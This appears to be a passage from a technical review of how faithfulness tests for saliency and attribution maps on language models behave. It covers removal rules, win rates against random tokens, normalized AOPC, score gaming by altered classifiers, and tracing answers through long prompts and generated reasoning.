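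Nine of the 18 lay between 45% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the paper's confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points either way. Others clearly failed, such as GPT-2's gradient maps on e-SNLI, which won only 29.5% of the time. In several short reviews, the gradient map for Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" instead of the adjectives, and it lost to every random set under both removal rules.

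Basu and Chakraborty also tested attention maps on reviews and other opinion texts in six more languages. The win rates ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across both removal rules.

| Model and language | Cutting out | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, German | 82.7% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek, German | 43.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1, French | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-2, French | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, Turkish | 79.3% | 81.6% |
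| GPT-2, Hindi | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese | 60.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Arabic | 37.1% | 23.5% |

Both extremes are German, so the language alone can't explain the spread. The figure for GPT-2 in French is doubtful. In a separate experiment that varied the number of tokens kept, the same model, language and kind of map had a win rate of 49.0% when the test kept 20% of tokens. With English reviews translated into French, the win rate was 37.6%.

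### Cutting out against infill

For attention maps on the English datasets, changing the removal rule changed the win rate by a median of about three points. Only four of the 28 differences exceeded ten points. The largest was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with cutting out to 42.6% with infill. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence for a map, and five of the 28 results crossed this threshold when the rule changed.

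Which method had the higher win rate depended partly on the length of the text. Cutting tokens out did better on short reviews for six of the seven models, while infill did better on long reviews for four. One likely reason is that cutting 80% of a long review leaves a string of disconnected words, while infill preserves the length.

Infill can produce abnormal English too, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", although Basu and Chakraborty describe it as the rule that keeps inputs similar to the training data. The inserted words may also be evidence. In e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, an unrelated word in either sentence can change the correct answer. But this can't fully explain the 44-point gap, because Qwen's attention maps won about 77% of the time under both rules and Llama 3.2's gradient maps stayed near 83%. The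 gap seems to come from a particular combination of model, map and fill.

The wording of the task instruction can matter as much as the removal rule. Across five wordings, the win rate of GPT-2's attention maps on short reviews ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%.

### How many words survive

Soft-NS and Soft-NC keep or drop each word with a probability given by its saliency. A saliency map with higher values keeps more words, so it can get a better Soft-NS score simply because the model receives more of the text. Huang and Chan measured this effect on long film reviews with Llama 3.1.

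| Map | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random values | 80 | 0.132 |

Random values beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own, which combines attention with gradients. Their correction raises every saliency value $s_i$ in a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

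$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one map gives four words the values 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. On average, 1.16 words are kept under the first map and 1.80 under the second. For $\pi=0.45$, the first map's $\alpha$ is 0.5, which turns its values into the second map's, so both get the same score. The corrected scores, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, are areas under the curve as $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each point.

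The correction removes the leak, but the model still receives unfamiliar inputs because the dropped words become zeroed embeddings. Zeroing embeddings was among the most damaging removal rules in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Pramanik and colleagues evaluated HETA with the uncorrected soft scores later in 2026, so differences in the number of words kept may account for some of HETA's lead.

With the correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on Llama, 0.919 against 0.887 for the next method. This lead came from BoolQ, where the scores were several times larger than on most of the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550 and came fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT (a method related to integrated gradients). On Mistral, random values had the best π-Soft-NC for short reviews.

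The scores also depend on whether the model can redistribute its attention after words are removed. When Huang and Chan fixed the attention weights at their values for the intact text, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on Llama.

Under ordinary deletion and insertion, Grad-ELLM came second or third on deletion and seventh of nine on insertion. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense maps, where many words have such similar values that slight noise can change their ranking, which is all the ordinary tests use.

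Noise in the order can't fully explain Grad-ELLM's insertion scores, because deletion uses the same order and Grad-ELLM did well on it. Results from a less dense version of the method support the noise explanation only partly. Its insertion score was better on Llama (0.158 against 0.175, where lower is better) but slightly worse on Mistral. Another possibility is that the method finds words whose removal damages the answer but that aren't enough to produce it on their own, such as one word of "lights off".

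### Comparing scores between models

A raw score can't show which of two models has the more faithful maps, because the best and worst possible scores differ between models. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four small models whose input has four parts, all equal to 1. Every model outputs 1 for the full input and 0 for an empty one. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC possible for each model across all removal orders.

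| How the model computes its output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if either of two parts is present, plus 0.3 if either of the others is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if both of two parts are present, plus 0.3 if both of the others are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

An AOPC of 0.60 is mediocre for the first two models, perfect for the third and impossible for the fourth. The highest possible AOPC also differs between trained classifiers. On short reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be good for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

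The proposed remedy, normalized AOPC, rescales each score to the range between its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Checking every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues use beam search for longer ones. With $N$ tokens and $B$ partial orders kept at each step, the search takes about $BN^2$ model runs per limit. For 512 tokens and $B=5$, that is about 1.3 million runs, and the calculation took roughly ten minutes per text. News articles needed $B=1{,}000$ for stable limits.

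The experiment covered twelve models, eight saliency methods and five datasets. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings before and after normalization. When they ranked models by comprehensiveness, the correlation ranged from 0.25 on news articles to 0.93 on long film reviews. When they ranked methods within a model, it never fell below 0.81. Normalization therefore matters mostly for claims that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compare models in this way, including Hase and colleagues' paper.

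Normalized scores still depend on the rule for removing tokens. The search for the limits uses the same altered texts, so it can find orders that score well because of how mask tokens affect the model's output. A faithful map then looks poor by comparison. The experiment also replaced removed tokens with mask tokens for BERT and end-of-sequence tokens for GPT-2, and rescaling doesn't make the two tests equivalent.

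### How to inflate a score

To show that text benchmarks can be gamed, Hsia and colleagues built an altered model that combines an ordinary classifier with a detector. The detector recognizes whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words, or lacks them. For an intact text, the altered model returns the classifier's usual prediction. It gives the original label a probability of 1 if only the highlighted words are present, and 0 if they are missing.

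On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention maps from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best real method, reached on the unaltered model. Sufficiency hardly changed, because the original classifier already had an average confidence of 85.8% when given only the highlighted words.

Training a model on masked texts doesn't prevent every way of cheating. EVAL-X, another set of metrics, scores the selected words using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal scores on EVAL-X, with maps that encode the label in the choice of words. For example, a map could select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

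A researcher who tests an unaltered model isn't cheating in this way, so these results don't show that published scores are inflated. ICE's comparison with random words might expose the altered model. If the detector reacts to any text with missing words, random sets also get high scores and the map no longer stands out. If the detector reacts only to the words its own map selects, the map would still score higher than the random sets.

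### Averaging over several removal rules

One way to deal with the flaws of individual removal rules is to use several and average the results. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages the results of cutting tokens out, hiding them with the attention mask and replacing them with the mask token. If the three rules' errors are independent and equal in size, averaging reduces the typical error by about 42%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the rules share, such as one caused by a model's poor handling of very short texts.

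In 23 of the 28 English comparisons in ICE, the attention map falls on the same side of the 55% line whether tokens are cut out or infilled, so averaging the two results can't change the verdict. In four of the five where they disagree, the average is above 55%, so averaging mostly turns disagreement into a positive result.

| Attention maps on e-SNLI | Cutting out | Retrieval infill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
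| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 64.6% |

The two averages are almost equal, but DeepSeek's maps beat random words under both rules, while Llama's do so under only one.

The average also depends on which rules it includes. In a test on 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention maps won 59.8% of the time when tokens were cut out, 12.9% when they were replaced with an "unknown word" token, and 13.4% when they were replaced with a padding token. The average of all three is 28.7%, which reverses the result from cutting tokens out alone. GPT-2 has no padding token, and common software uses its end-of-sequence token as both the padding and "unknown word" token. The last two rules may therefore be the same rule counted twice, which would explain why their results are so similar.

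Basu and Chakraborty leave the mask rules out of their main tests because those rules make GPT-2's output degenerate. This is reasonable, but meaningless output alone should give a saliency map a win rate near 50%, as it would any random set of tokens. A win rate of 13% points to a systematic effect of the fill or to many ties. Either way, someone has to judge which rules are valid before averaging their results.

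ICE's algorithm can also average the retained scores from cutting out and infill before comparing them with random sets, which gives more weight to the rule with the larger differences. Suppose a map retains 0.80 of the original score with cutting out and 0.40 with infill, while every random set retains 0.50 and 0.45. The map scores below every random set under infill, but its average of 0.60 is above their average of 0.475, so its combined win rate is 100%. Basu and Chakraborty mostly report the two rules separately and recommend treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the map.

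## Long contexts and generated reasoning

Language models often receive prompts of thousands of tokens and write long reasoning before they answer. The evidence for an answer may be far back in the prompt, and much of its influence passes through the reasoning. This causes problems that don't arise when a classifier labels a short review.

### The usual test

Researchers store one response from the model and rank the tokens or sentences of the prompt by saliency. Starting with the highest-ranked, they replace these in steps with end-of-sequence tokens, so that later tokens keep their original positions. After each step, they run the model on the damaged prompt followed by the stored response and compute $F(x)$, the log-likelihood of either the whole response or only the final answer. In this fixed-response scoring, one run scores every response token at once because the model doesn't generate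 new text.

To compare prompts, researchers rescale the results so that the intact prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0:

$$r_k=\frac{F(x^{(k)})-F(x^{(K)})}{F(x^{(0)})-F(x^{(K)})}$$

The deletion score is the area under this curve. Papers on language models usually call it "RISE", after the method that introduced the test. With $K$ equal steps and no values below 0, the area is at least $1/(2K)$, which is 0.025 for 20 steps.

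### Tracing an answer through the reasoning

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reasoning affects ordinary saliency maps. Qwen3-8B answered retrieval questions correctly both with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of an answer's saliency that fell on the model's own reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of key prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to less than 10% with it.

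Three recent methods try to trace the answer back to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, which uses an existing saliency method to estimate how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, and builds a graph from these estimates. CAGE sets negative values to zero, scales the values for each sentence to add up to 1, multiplies them along every path back to the prompt, and adds the products for each prompt sentence. Suppose an answer takes 0.2 of its saliency from prompt sentence 1 and 0.8 from a reasoning sentence, which takes 0.25 from prompt sentence 1 and 0.75 from prompt sentence 2. A map of direct effects gives the two prompt sentences 0.2 and 0, while CAGE gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

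Walker and Ewetz added the graph to five saliency methods and tested them on four models, using math problems, multi-step questions and a task of listing facts from the prompt. They masked one sentence at a time. The graph improved the average deletion score in every comparison, but by very different amounts. For example, it lowered a perturbation method's score on math from 0.195 to 0.154 with Qwen 3 8B. Another method's score on the fact-listing task fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

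Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, first finds which reasoning tokens contributed to the answer, then traces those tokens back to the prompt as one weighted group. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a 5,000-token response, while the fastest competitor took more than 38 minutes. Tracing every reasoning token separately gave a slightly better deletion score on multi-step questions, 0.116 compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace.

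*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal values in two runs, one on the original prompt and one with all the tested tokens masked. It divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so their positive and negative contributions add up exactly to that difference. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On math it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace.

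DeltaTrace has an advantage here because it divides up the effect of the same end-of-sequence masking that the test uses. None of these main comparisons includes a random control.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

All three studies also report Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which uses the map's values as well as its order. Let $m_k$ be the share of the map's total saliency that remains unmasked after step $k$. MAS is the area under

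$$r_k+\left|r_k-m_k\right|$$

after limiting the curve to the range from 0 to 1. Lower is better. Liang and colleagues also stretch the curve to fill that range. A map gets no penalty if the response loses probability at the same rate as the map loses saliency.

Suppose masking four sentences in order gives the rescaled outputs 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Three maps that rank the sentences in that order then have the same deletion score but different MAS values.

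| Saliency of the four sentences | Deletion score | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

MAS works well when each sentence has a separate effect, but it can penalize a sensible map when the model's output depends on having two sentences together. If masking either one lowers the output to 0, a map that gives them equal saliency gets a MAS of 0.50. A map that gives all the saliency to the first gets 0.25, the best possible score for two steps, even though both sentences are equally necessary.

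### When the response repeats the fact

In fixed-response scoring, the stored response often repeats facts from the prompt. The model can copy these facts from the response even after the test masks them in the prompt, a weakness that better saliency maps can't fix.

Suppose a long prompt contains the sentence "The access code is 7391". The response begins by noting that the code is 7391, reasons about the request, and ends with the answer "7391". The model might give the final answer these probabilities:

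| Masked text | Probability of the final "7391" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| The sentence in the prompt | 0.97 |
| The earlier mention in the response | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.01 |

If the test scores only the final answer, a map that correctly ranks the source sentence first gets a poor score, because masking that sentence has almost no effect.

Scoring the whole response helps because the first mention of the code depends on the prompt. If removing the code's only source from the prompt lowers the probability of that mention from 0.95 to 0.001, its log-probability falls by about 6.9. But the response also contains hundreds of ordinary words that depend on the rest of the prompt. If masking the whole prompt lowers the total log-probability by 140, the drop of 6.9 lowers the rescaled curve only from 1 to 0.95.

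The same fact can appear many times in long reasoning. According to *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, only a small part of such reasoning contributes meaningfully to the answer, and most of it is repetitive or truncated.

The small drop for the final answer shows that the model didn't need the prompt sentence once the reasoning was written, but not whether the answer originally came from that sentence. To test this, one can mask the sentence together with its later repetitions, or have the model write a new response without the sentence. A new response is slower to produce and may differ for unrelated reasons, so it takes several attempts to separate the effect of the missing sentence from ordinary variation.

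### Repeated evidence in the prompt

Long prompts also contain repeated information. A search system may retrieve overlapping passages, and a chat history may include the same instruction many times. As with the two copies of "fire", the output may not fall until the last copy is deleted.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for how much each section of a prompt adds to the others:

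$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\,T\mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Here $C_i$ is a section, such as a retrieved passage, $T$ is the model's output, and $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt. $I$ is the information the section provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. The method is also called RISE, but it is unrelated to the deletion score.

Under their first corollary, two exact copies both score zero. That is right for finding which sections someone could delete without loss, but it doesn't show that the model's output depends on having one of the copies. The corollary also contradicts their Proposition 1, that adding redundant text leaves the other scores unchanged. If a prompt has a single useful passage and someone adds a copy, the original's score falls from a positive number to zero.

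The experiments give little evidence that the score solves the problem. In 30 tests on GPT-2 with overlapping text, it gave exactly the same average results as leaving out one section at a time. In another test, which measured how much the methods split saliency among repeated sections, the new method did worse than attention, scoring 0.50 against 0.29 (lower is better).

A simpler remedy is to group passages that state the same fact, then mask each passage alone and the whole group at once. If only masking the whole group has a large effect, the evidence is important but redundant. Software can find exact copies easily, but someone has to decide which paraphrases belong in the same group.

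### Instructions and template tokens

Masking an instruction can disrupt a response more than masking any evidence. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, a perturbation method assigned 92% of the importance to the question and none to three of the other four prompt sections. They treat this as a failure, because removing the question disrupts the response regardless of the evidence. Their own method assigned the question almost no importance. That is hard to reconcile with their definition, since the other sections probably didn't reveal what the question was.

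How important an instruction looks also depends on which output is measured. Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply only "true" or "false", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. Without the instruction, the model might start with other words more often, and the two probabilities might fall to 0.18 and 0.01. The probability of "true" has fallen by 80%, so the instruction looks very important. But "true" is still 18 times as likely as "false", so the instruction had no effect on the choice between them.

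In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use the logarithm of this ratio to study whether one model can help explain another. They deleted segments from both the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, and the user's message. Across all segments, the movement in one model's internal vector explained about 11% of the variation in how strongly another model's output responded. The figure rose to about 43% when they considered only sentences from the passage. Deleting instructions or parts of the question may therefore change a model's internal state in ways that have little to do with its choice of answer.

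They also replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives on 400 reasoning problems. The models' outputs became more alike, with average agreement rising from 0.385 to 0.480, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But agreement between the shifts that the new prompts caused in each model was only 0.092. A result about how important an instruction is in one model may therefore not apply to another.

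Researchers can avoid some of these effects by limiting which tokens the test masks. DeltaTrace masks only chosen parts of the prompt and keeps the rest fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that reason about images, excludes chat-template tokens, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Evidence and instructions need separate tests, however, because excluding all instructions would miss cases where an instruction determined the answer, such as a line telling the model always to recommend a particular product.

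Question words can also outrank other evidence. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, FlashTrace's ten highest-ranked tokens included no part of the image. Many were answer letters, punctuation or words from the question. Yuan and colleagues rescaled the image and text values to match each part's measured effect on the response, which put seven image patches in the top ten. On average, the rescaling improved the deletion score for images and text together only slightly, from 0.200 to 0.187.

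### Words or sentences

Chlenski and colleagues also varied the size of the deleted segments. They compared eleven models on yes/no questions about passages and measured how well the effects of deletions in one model predicted those in another. The table gives the median squared correlation across pairs of models.

| Measure | Sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the answers | 0.718 | 0.719 |
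| Agreement on the effects of deletions | 0.451 | 0.168 |

These numbers measure agreement between models, not faithfulness. If two models rely on different words, faithful maps of them should disagree. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because removing one word often has little effect or breaks the grammar. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the sentence-level results, the agreement was still 0.175, so even 0.451 partly reflects something other than shared evidence.

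Agreement also depended on the prompt. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. On the first group of prompts, choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time.

A sentence usually contains a complete fact, so masking one is more likely to have a clear effect. But masking whole sentences makes the test coarser. A prompt with five sentences of equal length allows only five steps, so the best possible deletion score is 0.10, compared with 0.025 for a test with 20 steps. Scores from CAGE's sentence test and FlashTrace's token test are therefore not comparable, even when both use the same model and dataset.

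Combining token values into a sentence value requires another choice. If a sentence contains one token worth +3 and another worth −3, its total is 0. Liang and colleagues emphasize that DeltaTrace's signed values keep their meaning when added up, but rank sentences by the sum of the positive values alone, which is 3 here. Longer sentences also have more tokens to add, so they can rank higher without containing stronger evidence.

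### Forcing the curve to fall

Yuan and colleagues' protocol changes the curves before measuring the area. The test blurs image regions and replaces question words with padding tokens in up to 20 groups, while the stored response stays fixed. Each point on the deletion curve then becomes the lowest value so far:

$$\tilde r_k=\min_{j\le k} r_j$$

For insertion, each point becomes the highest value so far. Liang and colleagues apply the same running minimum to text instead of images and describe it as part of the released FlashTrace test.

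If the rescaled outputs are 1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the area under the curve is 0.45. Taking the running minimum removes the recovery from 0.2 to 0.7. The outputs become 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the area falls to 0.275.

The correction can also change which map scores better. A second map with outputs 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 has an area of 0.35 with or without the correction. That area is better than the first map's on the original curves but worse on the corrected ones.

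The running minimum removes every rise in the curve. One argument for this correction is that removing evidence shouldn't make a response more likely, so a rise is probably noise from an unusual input. But noise can also push the output down, and the running minimum keeps those dips and lowers the rest of the curve to match. In the extreme case, a curve that falls to 0 at the first step gets the best possible score even if the output then recovers to 0.8.

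A rise can also be a real effect of masking. If a prompt contains a correct note and an outdated one that contradicts it, masking the outdated note can make the correct answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the size of their values regardless of sign, so when a method assigns signed values, tokens that strongly oppose the answer may be masked early. The correction then hides the rise that would show that these tokens oppose the answer.

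This matters most for very low scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace scored 0.028 and FlashTrace 0.033, against a minimum of 0.025. Masking the first 5% of tokens therefore nearly always brought the response down to its fully masked level. The corrected scores can't show whether the response recovered afterwards. Reporting the area with and without the correction would show this and require no extra model runs.

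The studies also use different output scales. Liang and colleagues rescale the total log-probability, while Yuan and colleagues convert the average log-probability per token to a probability before rescaling it. Suppose this average is −0.5 for the intact prompt, −1.5 halfway through the test and −2.5 at the end. The halfway point is 0.50 on the first scale and 0.27 on the second, so the second gives a lower deletion score for the same model outputs.

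### Low cost and planted evidence

Fixed-response tests are still useful because they take little compute and don't require anyone to label the evidence. A 20-step curve takes 21 runs, so testing one method on all 1,243 of Liang and colleagues' examples takes about 26,000 runs. Generating a new 5,000-token response at each step would instead take 5,000 successive predictions per step. However, the tests need the probabilities of the response's tokens. Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because the models' public interfaces don't provide those probabilities.

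Researchers can also check the results on text where the relevant sentences are known. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a fair share of the saliency. CAGE improved the deletion score in all 20 comparisons, but improved this measure in 17. The measure assumes that every original sentence matters about equally, which is unlikely for sentences that only give background.

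Liang and colleagues measured how much of the known evidence ranked near the top of each map. In the first three tasks, a long prompt contained facts under different keys, and the question asked for two, four or eight of them. The last column gives the share of the planted text that ranked in the top 10% or, for HotpotQA, the share of questions whose supporting sentences all ranked in the top 30%.

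| Task | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Evidence found (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | FlashTrace | 0.068 | 46.3% |
| Two keys | DeltaTrace | 0.072 | 67.2% |
| Four keys | FlashTrace | 0.113 | 39.6% |
| Four keys | DeltaTrace | 0.145 | 47.2% |
| Eight keys | FlashTrace | 0.352 | 7.7% |
| Eight keys | DeltaTrace | 0.429 | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA | AttnLRP | 0.155 | 87.5% |
| HotpotQA | DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 85.4% |

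FlashTrace has the better deletion score on all three retrieval tasks, but DeltaTrace finds more of the planted evidence, possibly because the deletion score covers the whole response, including its general wording, while the planted sentences contain only the requested facts. FlashTrace also used one tracing step for the deletion test and three for finding evidence, so its scores in the two columns come from different maps.

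On HotpotQA, the relevance-propagation method AttnLRP found the full evidence for 42 of 48 questions and DeltaTrace found it for 41, yet their deletion scores differ widely. This may be because the deletion test is based on token rankings and the evidence test on sentence rankings. AttnLRP may identify the right sentences but rank the tokens within them poorly.

A researcher can also check directly whether the model used a planted fact by changing the fact. For example, the researcher changes the code in the prompt from 7391 to 5208 and has the model write a new response. If the answer changes to 5208, the model took it from that sentence, regardless of the deletion score.
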